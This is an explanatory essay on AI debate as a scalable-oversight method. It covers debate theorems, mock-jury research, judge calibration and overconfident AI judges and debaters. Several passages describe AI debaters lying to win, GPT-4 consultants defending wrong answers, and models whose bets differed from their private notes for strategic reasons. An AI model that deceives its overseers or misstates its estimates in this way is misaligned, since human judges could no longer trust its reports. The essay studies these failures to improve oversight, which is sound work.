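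*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a related theorem for honest debaters with limited computing power. Its definition lets the debaters and the judge question copies that cannot communicate with one another, and lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript. As in the later protocol that counts the bits a judge must read, Alice writes out her whole computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

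Suppose builders have strengthened the footbridge, which can now carry 55 tonnes. Alice argues that it is safe and submits this record.

| Line | Alice's entry | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A packed crowd on the north span weighs 70 × 0.5 = 35 tonnes | Drawings |
| 2 | A packed crowd on the south span weighs 50 × 0.5 = 25 tonnes | Drawings |
| 3 | The whole crowd weighs 35 + 25 = 50 tonnes | Lines 1 and 2 |
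| 4 | A photograph of the bearings shows no serious rust | Photograph |
| 5 | The bridge can carry 55 tonnes and is in good condition, so it is safe | Lines 3 and 4 |

Bob redoes the calculation and names line 3. The judge reads the three figures, adds 35 and 25, gets 60 and decides for Bob without looking at the photograph. If Bob had named line 5, he would have lost, because line 5, though false, follows from the lines above it. If Alice had lied about the rust instead, Bob would have named line 4 and somebody would have had to look at the photograph. That would still be only one human judgement if the record had a million lines and a thousand photographs.

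In general, let *T* be the number of steps in the computation and *l* the length of the longest question that it puts to a human. The theorem says that

- each honest debater's work is O(*T* log *T*),
- the judge's work is O(*l* log *T*),
- the number of human judgements is O(1),

where O(…) means "grows no faster than in proportion to". O(1) therefore means a fixed number, however long the computation is.

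If Alice's answer is true, she can write down the correct record, and every line Bob might name will pass. If her answer is false, at least one line of her record doesn't follow from the entries it depends on, because otherwise the record would end in the true answer. Bob can find such a line by running the computation himself. The honest side therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs to do little more than the computation itself. Writing down the record, like questioning a copy, fixes Alice's claims before she hears the objection.

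Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for human judgements that vary from person to person. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob disputes this, and human raters look at the study. If the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, Alice wins.

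In this version the number of human judgements still doesn't depend on the length of the record, but it is enormous. It depends on a number *K*, which measures how much the final answer can change when people's judgements shift slightly. The protocol asks for

192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100

judgements of the disputed line, or about 20 million when *K* is 1. It needs so many because small errors on many lines could add up, so the raters have to detect when Alice's figure is off by as little as a sixth of a percentage point. A poll of 1,000 people would get within about three points. A more careful proof might need far fewer raters, but "constant" doesn't mean "few".

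The human judgements are also used only in training. Once the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice and Bob continue to debate with no human involved, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The user has no check of her own and relies on the fact that Bob had an incentive to object and didn't.

### Copies share their mistakes

The copies are independent only in what they have read during the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer can make a copy by giving the same model the question without the earlier messages. Because every copy is the same model, an error from training will usually reappear in all of them.

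Suppose Alice's error is to put the weight of a crowd at a third of a tonne per square metre instead of half a tonne. She calculates that a crowd on the original bridge weighs exactly 40 tonnes, its rated load, and calls the design safe. Ten copies of her all give the same figure, so Bob learns that she isn't improvising. If Bob is also a copy of the same model, he shares the error and can't identify the faulty line, so the judge never checks the figure.

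A contradiction between copies is better evidence than an agreement. When two copies contradict each other, at least one of their answers is wrong or badly put. When they agree, the claim may be true, but the model may also be mistaken or have prepared a consistent lie. If Bob is honest and knows the claim is false, he can refute the lie, because even a consistent false story must contain a false step, but he can't refute a mistake he shares.

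The theorem excludes this situation by assuming that honest debaters can predict human judgement accurately and that this judgement is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds when people are wrong about some of the questions. They also limit the theorem to answers that a person could in principle check by reading the whole argument, however long that took.

### Questions from the judge

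A judge who asks her own questions can direct the debaters to whatever she is unsure about. Khan and colleagues were surprised to find that their human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment after each round or only read the finished transcript. The debaters had three rounds and 150 words a speech.

The short format may explain part of this. Debaters couldn't answer questions asked after the third round, and answering earlier ones left them fewer words for everything else. The judge also didn't know the story, so she may not have known what to ask. The debaters knew it and were already looking for points that would embarrass each other, so an opponent with a copy of the text may be a better questioner than the judge.

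*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested judges' questions in preliminary experiments with its larger Qwen model, found no significant effect on accuracy, and dropped the feature. Neither result rules out a small benefit, which a preliminary test could easily miss. But both are consistent with the informal debates about invented continents, in which a judge who could ask a few factual questions did worse than one who could ask none.

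Michael and colleagues let their judges ask questions in every condition, so they couldn't measure what the questions added. Their consultancies show how much the effect of questioning depends on who is being questioned. In some, a judge got a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage by questioning them carefully. Overall, though, human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

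Michael and colleagues suggest a reason for this odd result. A judge who catches the consultant in a clumsy lie, or gets it to argue well for the other side, has a strong sign that it is defending the wrong answer. When the consultant is honest, she finds no such sign, but that doesn't prove its honesty, so she may go on suspecting it. A more skilled model would presumably tell fewer clumsy lies.

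Michael and colleagues still recommend letting judges ask questions in future debates, so that they can ask for clarification or insist that a debater answer a particular point. When a real user's question is ambiguous, the debaters may also need to ask her what she wants to know before they commit to an answer.

### Cross-examining experts in front of a jury

Courts have relied on cross-examination for much longer, and lawyers often treat its value as obvious. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the United States Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude unreliable science. The justices expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions about the burden of proof to counter any that was admitted anyway.

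Psychologists test whether cross-examination helps jurors recognize flawed research by showing mock jurors different versions of the same trial, some with sound research and some with flawed research. Suppose that without cross-examination, jurors believe the expert 70% of the time in both versions. A useful cross-examination might lower that to 40% when the research is flawed and leave it at 70% when the research is sound. One that merely makes jurors suspicious might lower it to 40% in both versions. An experiment that included only flawed research would make the two cross-examinations look equally good.

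Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), in *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, made this comparison using a case about a hostile workplace. They varied whether the expert's study measured what it was supposed to measure and whether other scientists generally accepted the research. Participants responded to general acceptance but not to the study's quality, and cross-examination did not make them more sensitive to quality. The participants were using something like Goldman's appeal to other experts, which is reasonable for a novice but doesn't help when a respected study is badly designed.

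A lawyer also has to know what to ask. Kovera reviewed the next two decades of this research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one study, 95% of lawyers said they would try to have an expert's testimony excluded, whether her research was well or badly designed. Their plans for cross-examining her rarely mentioned design faults, and they challenged the good design as often as the bad ones. A judge would learn as little from such objections as from a critic who had stopped conceding.

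Even informed cross-examination may not help jurors tell good evidence from bad. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises a 2019 experiment by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera, in which 192 mock jurors heard from a psychologist who had tested people's intelligence. In some versions her test was unreliable, and in others she already expected a particular result when she gave it. Under informed cross-examination, she admitted that her expectations could have made the test invalid, or said that the test had only average reliability. The jurors still did not evaluate good tests differently from bad ones. Chorn and Kovera acknowledge that their script may have been poor, but they couldn't think of anything else a lawyer might have added.

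Cross-examination helped jurors more when the flaw was a missing control group. If a researcher reports that 60% of men behaved badly after seeing a suggestive advertisement, a juror may never wonder how many would have done so without it, but most people can see why that matters once a lawyer asks. In two experiments, jurors became better at spotting this flaw after such questioning. Chorn and Kovera suggest that people are more familiar with the idea of a missing control group than with test reliability.

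An opposing expert, who is closer to a rival debater, often made jurors doubt the experts on both sides. Kovera's review discusses an experiment in which jurors read about a defence expert whose research was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who ignored the quality of that research, or one who criticised its methods. Either kind of opposing testimony made jurors convict more often, whatever the quality of the defence expert's research. They had concluded that scientists disagreed, so they trusted neither expert. In a later study, an opposing expert helped jurors tell good research from bad by using a visual demonstration to take them through the flaws and explain why each one undermined the conclusion.

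Cross-examination can affect jurors strongly even when it is unclear whether it has made them more discerning. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) tested jurors at a county courthouse with a case that depended on a forensic dentist's testimony. Jurors found the dentist less credible when he was questioned about his subjective methods and his exposure to biasing information. They may have been right to do so, but the result would look the same if they had simply become suspicious of him.

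This research makes it hard to expect that questioning will generally help a layperson tell good evidence from bad, even though mock trials are shorter than real ones and have no legal consequences. Questioning helped when she could understand the flaw for herself once somebody pointed it out. Otherwise it did little or made her distrust good evidence too.

### How often verdicts in court are wrong

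The mock-jury results would matter less if courts, with their cross-examination, nearly always reached the truth. Their accuracy is hard to measure because there is no record of the correct verdicts to check against. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2007) instead compares juries' verdicts with trial judges' opinions in 271 American criminal cases. The judges wrote down how they would have decided while the juries were still deliberating. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the cases, so in the other 23% one of them was wrong.

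Suppose both are right with probability *p* and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77,

which gives a *p* of about 0.87. As the Innocence Project's *Study* reports, Spencer concluded that juries were right at most 87% of the time, assuming that judges are at least as accurate as juries. That is about one wrong verdict in eight. He did not treat the judge's opinion as the correct answer, and he said it would take a much larger study to predict the accuracy of juries properly.

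The true figure could be well below 87%, because judge and jury hear the same witnesses. If a convincing liar fools both in 10% of cases, they are both right in only 67%. If each is right in half of the 23% where they disagree, their accuracy is 78.5%. Judge and jury, like copies of a model, can agree because they make the same mistake. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, found essentially the same rate of agreement as a famous study of trials held almost 50 years earlier.

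A single error rate also doesn't distinguish wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals. A system that demands proof beyond reasonable doubt should acquit some guilty people in order to convict fewer innocent ones. *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (Spencer, 2007) shows how repeated ratings of the same cases can separate the two errors, though its cases were not a random sample.

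In 2014, the American law professor Samuel Gross and three colleagues estimated how many people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. These cases get unusually close scrutiny while an execution is possible, but many prisoners have their sentences reduced to life imprisonment, and the search for mistakes then mostly stops. Counting exonerations therefore misses innocent people whose cases nobody reopened. Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, to estimate that about 4% of the prisoners would be exonerated if every one of them stayed under threat of execution. They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who are innocent.

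The two estimates are compatible, because Spencer counted wrong acquittals as well as wrong convictions, and death sentences are a small and unusual group. Neither measures how much cross-examination contributes, because there is no comparable set of trials without it.

### How courts differ from AI debates

Some failings of courts should be easier to avoid with AI debaters. Michael and colleagues list several problems with adversarial trials: one lawyer may be far more skilled than the other, American prosecutors usually have more money and better access to the police and laboratories, and lawyers can withhold evidence to surprise the other side. A developer can have the same model argue both sides of a debate with the same documents. Long debates between AI models are also cheap, whereas the cost of a full trial pushes many defendants into plea bargains.

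Many countries use an inquisitorial system instead, in which a neutral magistrate directs the investigation and questions the witnesses. Michael and colleagues point out that an AI magistrate would already have to seek the truth, and getting a model to do that is the problem debate is meant to solve.

Courts are better protected in other ways. They have rules about what evidence a jury may hear, while most debates let a debater assert anything that fits the word limit. The program that marks genuine quotations is a small safeguard of the same kind. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury and usually gains nothing from the verdict. An AI debater is both advocate and witness, so it benefits from winning, and it loses only some reward if the judge catches it lying.

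A judge could penalize lying herself by deciding against any debater she catches, as the 2018 proposal envisaged. Michael and colleagues didn't instruct their judges to do this, because an honest debater can misread a story, but the judges usually did it anyway when a lie was obvious. This went wrong when a dishonest debater persuaded the judge that his honest opponent had lied. At least once, the honest debater did lie, thinking it would help him win.

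Courts cannot restore a witness to an earlier state of mind. The closest they come is keeping witnesses out of the courtroom until they testify, so that they can't fit their stories to one another's. Questioning a copy prevents this kind of adjustment much more thoroughly, so mock-jury research provides little evidence about whether it works. That research is relevant to the last step, when a layperson hears an answer and has to decide what it means.

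### Answers that the judge can check

Suppose the footbridge judge may ask one question of the engineer who says the design is safe. If she asks whether he is sure about metal fatigue, he will say yes, and she will again have to judge his manner. It is better to ask which drawing shows the beam that carries the extra load, because she can check his answer against the drawing. She could also check an answer against a calculation, a marked quotation or an earlier answer from a copy of the debater.

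The judge must also understand what the comparison means. Chorn and Kovera's expert admitted the weakness of her test, but the jurors made no use of the admission. The lawyer got a true and relevant answer, but the jurors first needed someone to explain why a tester's expectations matter. In a debate, the opponent could explain this, but the judge would then have to check the explanation.

Before she hears a reply, a judge could write down what would count against the person giving it. For the beam, she might write "no drawing shows it". For metal fatigue, she may not be able to write anything, because she can't tell which of the engineer's possible answers would count against him. In that case, even if her question sounded good, his reply will just be another argument for her to assess.

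## Measuring and tracking the judge's confidence

A judge who can't tell which answers would count against an engineer planning a cycle route can still say how sure she is of her verdict. If her stated confidence matches how often she is right, the council can act on the verdicts she is sure of and reopen the rest. The engineer can also see whether she was nearly certain or barely persuaded.

In the fullest version of this remedy, the judge gives a probability before the debate, after each round and at the end. Experimenters score her probabilities on questions with an answer key. If she scores well, the council sets a threshold, such as 90%, and accepts a verdict only if her probability is above it.

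The judge's opening probability helps separate what she learned from what she already believed, and the later ones show when she changed her mind. In 8% of the wrongly judged debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge switched sides and ended the debate at once, so nobody could reply to the argument that had persuaded her. They suggest requiring at least one more round after such a switch.

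They also used the probabilities to measure how quickly judges approached the truth. A judge gains one bit of information when her probability for the correct answer doubles, for example from 50% to 100%. On average, judges gained 0.09 bits per round in debates between people and 0.01 in consultancies.

The debaters in that experiment could see the judge's probabilities. This could help an honest debater notice that the judge had not understood a point, but it could also help a dishonest one find out which lies were working.

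### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score, originally devised for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between the judge's confidence and what turned out to be true. If *pᵢ* is her probability for the answer she chose in case *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, then over *N* cases

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ(*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time. If she always reports 90%, her score is

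0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.

If she always reports 60%, it is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

Saying 60% every time gives her the lowest score of any fixed figure, so she does best by being honest about her accuracy. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, no matter how often she is right.

The score also depends on whether the judge can tell her good verdicts from her doubtful ones. The judge in the earlier example saw the decisive flaw in 60 disputes out of a hundred and guessed in the other 40, getting half of those right. If she reports 100% when she saw the flaw and 50% when she guessed, she scores 0.10. Her colleague, who relied on a procedure that is right four times out of five, can only report 80% every time and scores 0.16. Both judges are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores better because she knows which of her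 verdicts were guesses.

The logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The worst possible Brier score for one verdict is 1, while the logarithmic penalty for putting 100% on the wrong answer is infinite.

Researchers can measure calibration on its own by sorting verdicts into confidence bands, such as 70% to 80%, and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band, and it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated judge.

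### Debate, consultancy and overconfidence

In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after each session. Debate improved the judges' Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges started out worse than that baseline and finished slightly better than it after a debate, but much worse after a consultancy.

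Even 0.231 is not a good score. The judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates, and they would have scored a better 0.21 by reporting 70.1% confidence in every verdict. Being too sure of some verdicts and not sure enough of others hurt their score more than varying their confidence helped it.

The confidence scale may explain part of the judges' poor calibration. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges who began a debate with a confidence of 40 or less were right about 57% of the time. Someone choosing between two answers should switch if she thinks hers is only 30% likely to be true, so these judges probably didn't mean their numbers as probabilities. Scoring the numbers as probabilities makes the judges look worse calibrated than they were. The comparison between debate and consultancy is safer, because judges used the same scale in both. The scale doesn't explain why judges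 were most overconfident when they reported confidence above 80.

Hearing from a single adviser made judges more confident even when they were wrong. Among mainstream judges who gave the wrong answer both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20.0 points in these consultancies and 9.9 points in debates.

Michael and colleagues, who asked judges directly for probabilities, also found better calibration in debates. The expected calibration error of final verdicts was 0.11 when people debated and 0.17 when they acted as consultants. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, the error was 0.16 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy. Below 90% confidence, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident, while judges of human consultancies were overconfident. Between 90% and 100%, judges were overconfident in every condition.

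For a council that plans to act on near-certain verdicts, overconfidence in those verdicts is the most damaging kind. In the human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts. Ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys may explain some of the shortfall, but the judges knew about these problems and could have allowed for them.

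Khan and colleagues likewise found that their human judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies. When they discarded verdicts the judges were unsure of, the remaining verdicts were also more accurate after debates, at every confidence threshold they tried.

Carro and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from "not at all" to "extremely" confident. A judge guessing between two answers might report 0 or 50, so the ratings are not probabilities and cannot give a meaningful Brier score. They still show whether confidence and accuracy rose and fell together. The table separates judges who held the true general belief about the topic from those who held the false one.

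| Condition and general belief | Accuracy before and after | Mean confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, true belief (48 judges) | 60.4% → 58.3% | 57.8 → 72.7 |
| Consultancy, false belief (32 judges) | 37.5% → 34.4% | 57.0 → 74.4 |
| Consultancy, all (80 judges) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Debate, true belief (47 judges) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 55.3 → 66.2 |
| Debate, false belief (45 judges) | 20.0% → 44.4% | 61.2 → 69.6 |
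| Debate, all (92 judges) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |

Consultancy raised confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy. After debates, both rose, but judges who started with the false belief were slightly more confident than the others and right far less often. Discussing the debate with other judges also raised confidence without improving accuracy. In groups of people, average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. A judge may feel that she understands a case better after discussing it with colleagues, but the council has no reason to treat her extra confidence as evidence that she does.

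A judge's confidence before the debate may also affect how much they can learn from it. Rahman and colleagues found that debates corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers judges had given with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those given with high confidence. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who began less sure gained about four percentage points more than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

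### Accepting only the most confident verdicts

The right threshold depends on how much harm acting on a wrong verdict does compared with the benefit of acting on a correct one. Suppose the council gains one unit whenever it acts on a correct verdict and loses nine whenever it acts on a wrong one. If a verdict has probability *p* of being right, acting on it gains *p* − 9(1 − *p*) units on average, so the council should act only when *p* is above 90%. But if the judge is right just 75% of the time when she reports a little over 90%, acting on those verdicts loses the council an average of 1.5 units each time.

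Carro and colleagues tested confidence thresholds on a pooled sample of judges from their debate and deliberation conditions. Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were accurate. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were 74.0% accurate. A threshold of 85 kept only 27.6% of the verdicts, and these were 75.0% accurate.

If the council held a hundred hearings like these, it would accept about 28 verdicts at the threshold of 85, 21 of them right and 7 wrong. It would set aside the other 72, of which about 56% would have been right. The judges' confidence was therefore informative, but even after setting aside nearly three quarters of the verdicts, the council would be left with far too many errors for a decision about a bridge. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 hardly helped, so the remaining mistakes did not come mainly from judges who were only moderately sure.

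Trained judges did better. In a talk about the experiment by Michael and colleagues, Bowman reported that judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. He found this both reassuring and worrying, because the debaters had come in for several hours a week over several months and talked at length about how to debate carefully. His rule that judges should stay at 50/50 unless they have fully satisfactory reasons to favor an answer is meant to prevent such mistakes, but it leaves many debates without a verdict.

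A panel can weight its judges' verdicts by confidence without discarding any of them. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, added up the confidence behind each answer, and took the answer with the higher total. If two judges choose "safe" with confidences of 40 and 45 and the third chooses "unsafe" with 95, the group's answer is "unsafe". The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards.

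A simple majority vote in the same groups rose by the same 19.4 percentage points, from 43.1% to 62.5%, so most of that gain did not come from the weights. After the debates, weighting produced the right answer in 47 groups and majority voting in 45. The judges never met, and their groups existed only in the analysis.

Adding up three judges' confidences rarely changes the majority result, because the dissenting judge must be surer than the other two combined. If the judges' confidences were calibrated and their errors independent, the correct weight for each vote would be log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the judge's confidence. A judge at 95% would then outweigh fourteen judges at 55%. This weighting would be dangerous with judges who are overconfident above 90%, since a single confident mistake could overturn a sensible majority.

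### AI judges that are confidently wrong

AI judges can easily give a probability with every verdict, but the number may have little to do with accuracy. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 no instructions about what to believe, its average confidence after debates was 84.7, fairly close to its accuracy of 78.9%. When they told it to hold the true general belief, it was right 93.4% of the time with an average confidence of 82.2. When they told it to hold the false one, it was right 8.1% of the time with an average confidence of 79.9. Accuracy differed by 85 percentage points between these two groups but confidence by little more than two, so a confidence threshold of 75 or 80 would have done little to separate them.

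The model may just have been following the instruction, but an AI judge that had learned a false belief in training might show as little sign of it.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) proposed a measure of how confidently judges accept false answers. The study used questions that people often answer with misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, another argued forcefully for a false one, and a third judged between them and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Neither side could reply to the other. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

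The researchers divided the rating by 5 and multiplied it by the probability that the model's own output assigned to its chosen answer. A judge that rates itself 4 and gives its choice a probability of 92% therefore has a combined confidence *c* of 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74. The confidence-weighted persuasion override rate is

(sum of *c* over wrong verdicts) ÷ (sum of *c* over all verdicts).

Suppose a judge is wrong three times out of ten. If its confidence is 0.9 when wrong and 0.5 when right, its confidence-weighted error rate is 2.7 ÷ 6.2, or about 44%. If its confidence is 0.3 when wrong and 0.9 when right, the rate is 0.9 ÷ 7.2, or about 13%. If it is equally confident in every answer, the rate is 30%, the same as its plain error rate. Comparing the two rates therefore shows whether the judge is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

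Agarwal and Khanna found that the models usually assigned a higher probability to their choice when it was right. The models' ratings of their own confidence were a less reliable sign of a right choice. Phi-4, one of the largest of the five models, still rated its confidence highly when it chose the false answer. Most of the models made confident mistakes least often when each side had 90 to 120 words, and some made them more often again when the arguments were longer.

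The test favoured the falsehood, because only the side defending it could use persuasion and no opponent could expose it, so the test is weak evidence of how often judges fail in a proper debate. But a judge that hears one forceful speech and one dry one is in much the same position as a judge whose honest debater argues badly.

### Debaters who both expect to win

The judge might also look to the debaters' confidence. Each knows the subject better than she does, so a debater who privately expected to lose would give her useful evidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested whether AI debaters can tell how they are doing. Ten models held 60 debates on policy motions, and after each of three speeches both sides privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

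The debaters' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%.

Prasad and Nguyen call this outcome logically impossible, which is too strong. Each debater gave its last estimate after writing its own closing speech but before reading its opponent's, so the two had slightly different information and could both have reasonably expected to win a particular debate. Their average estimate is harder to justify, because every debate has one winner and one loser. Calibrated debaters must therefore average 50% over many debates, however much information each has.

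The overconfidence persisted when models debated copies of themselves, with average estimates rising from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, human college debaters were also overconfident, giving themselves a 65% chance on average. The standard deviation of their estimates was 35 points, compared with about 8 for the models.

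Confidence rose less when Prasad and Nguyen prompted the models to consider why their opponent might win. Average confidence went from 67.0% to 70.1%, still well above 50%, so the prompt slowed the growth of overconfidence rather than removing it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge their position better.

Reading a debater's private reasoning might not reveal its real estimate. When the models could see each other's bets and had written a number in their private notes, the bet differed from that number about a fifth of the time. In some notes, the models wrote that they were choosing a bet for strategic reasons.

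These estimates are about winning, and a debater can expect to win with a false answer. Policy motions also have no answer key. Prasad and Nguyen tried using panels of AI judges to determine who had won, but different models disagreed, and the same model sometimes gave different verdicts on an identical debate. The judge of a footbridge hearing should therefore give very little weight to an advocate's certainty.

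### Confidence where nobody has the answer

Experimenters can measure calibration only on questions whose answers they know, and they need many such questions. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when she reports 95% confidence. In 20 such verdicts, she has about a 39% chance of getting at least 19 right, so a council testing her could easily conclude that her figure was accurate. The council may not have many more than 20 cases to test her on if the disputes are about unusual bridges.

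The council also has to assume that the judge's calibration carries over to questions without an answer key. Bowman proposed training judges extensively in fields where people can check the answers, then having them judge in a much harder and less familiar field. He called whether this would work a big open question. He also worried that people may have blind spots that no amount of correction removes. A judge with such a blind spot could be well calibrated across the practice questions and still be confidently wrong on a question without a key.

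Stronger debaters create a further difficulty because training favours whatever makes the judge confident. In both Bowman's plan and the scoring used by Michael and colleagues, a debater's reward grows with the judge's confidence in its answer.

Suppose the judge reports 90% confidence whenever one side's case looks airtight. With ordinary debaters, this happens in 50 of 100 hearings, and the case that looks airtight is true in 45 of them, so her confidence is accurate. After training, both sides argue better. One side's case now looks airtight in 80 of 100 hearings and is true in 60. The judge still reports 90% in these hearings, but she is right in only 75% of them. She could not tell from her own experience that anything had changed, and the council could find out only by testing her again with the trained debaters on questions whose answers it knows.

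Michael and colleagues hope that debate can "fail gracefully", leaving the judge uncertain rather than confidently wrong when the arguments are too complex for her. Faced with an obfuscated argument, she would report 50%, and the council would know to look elsewhere for an answer. The researchers point out that this requires judges to be well calibrated at high confidence, where their own judges had the most trouble.

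Calibration also describes a set of verdicts, not a single one, so it can hide the same kind of weakness as the council's 95% record did. A judge who reports 75% confidence in each of a hundred hearings and is right in 75 of them is perfectly calibrated overall. But if she is right in 68 of the 80 hearings about crowd loads and only 7 of the 20 about metal fatigue, the council would do better to bet against her on fatigue.

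### Whether a calibrated 75% is knowledge

Suppose the judge's calibration does hold for cases like this one, and she reports a 75% chance that the bridge is unsafe. That isn't quite a claim that the bridge is unsafe, and even if we treat it as one, she doesn't know that it's true. One in four such verdicts is wrong, so even a true one could easily have been false, and a belief like that fails the safety condition for knowledge. A simple reliabilist might accept a process that is right three times out of four, but few would set the standard for knowledge so low.

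Her report is better understood as an honest statement that she doesn't know. It is more useful to the council than a bare "unsafe" that happens to be correct, because the council can see that it needs further tests. On Sarah Moss's view, the judge may still know that the bridge is *probably* unsafe. That would depend on her grounds for the 75% figure, since a person could also arrive at it by luck.

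Even if she reported a higher number, she would not necessarily know the answer. Suppose she reported 98% only because nearly all bridges of some type turn out to be unsafe. She would have given the same figure if this bridge had been sound, just as the court would convict anyone in the stadium. If she instead reported 98% because she had worked out the weight of a crowd, a different deck or rated load would have changed her answer.

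The council can't tell how much the judge knows from a single probability for the whole verdict. Two judges might both report 75%, one because she found the defending engineer's manner unconvincing, and the other because she is sure that a crowd weighs 60 tonnes but less sure that no hidden beam carries the extra load. The second judge knows something about the bridge. If she gives one probability for the crowd's weight and another for the beam, the council can send somebody to look for the beam.
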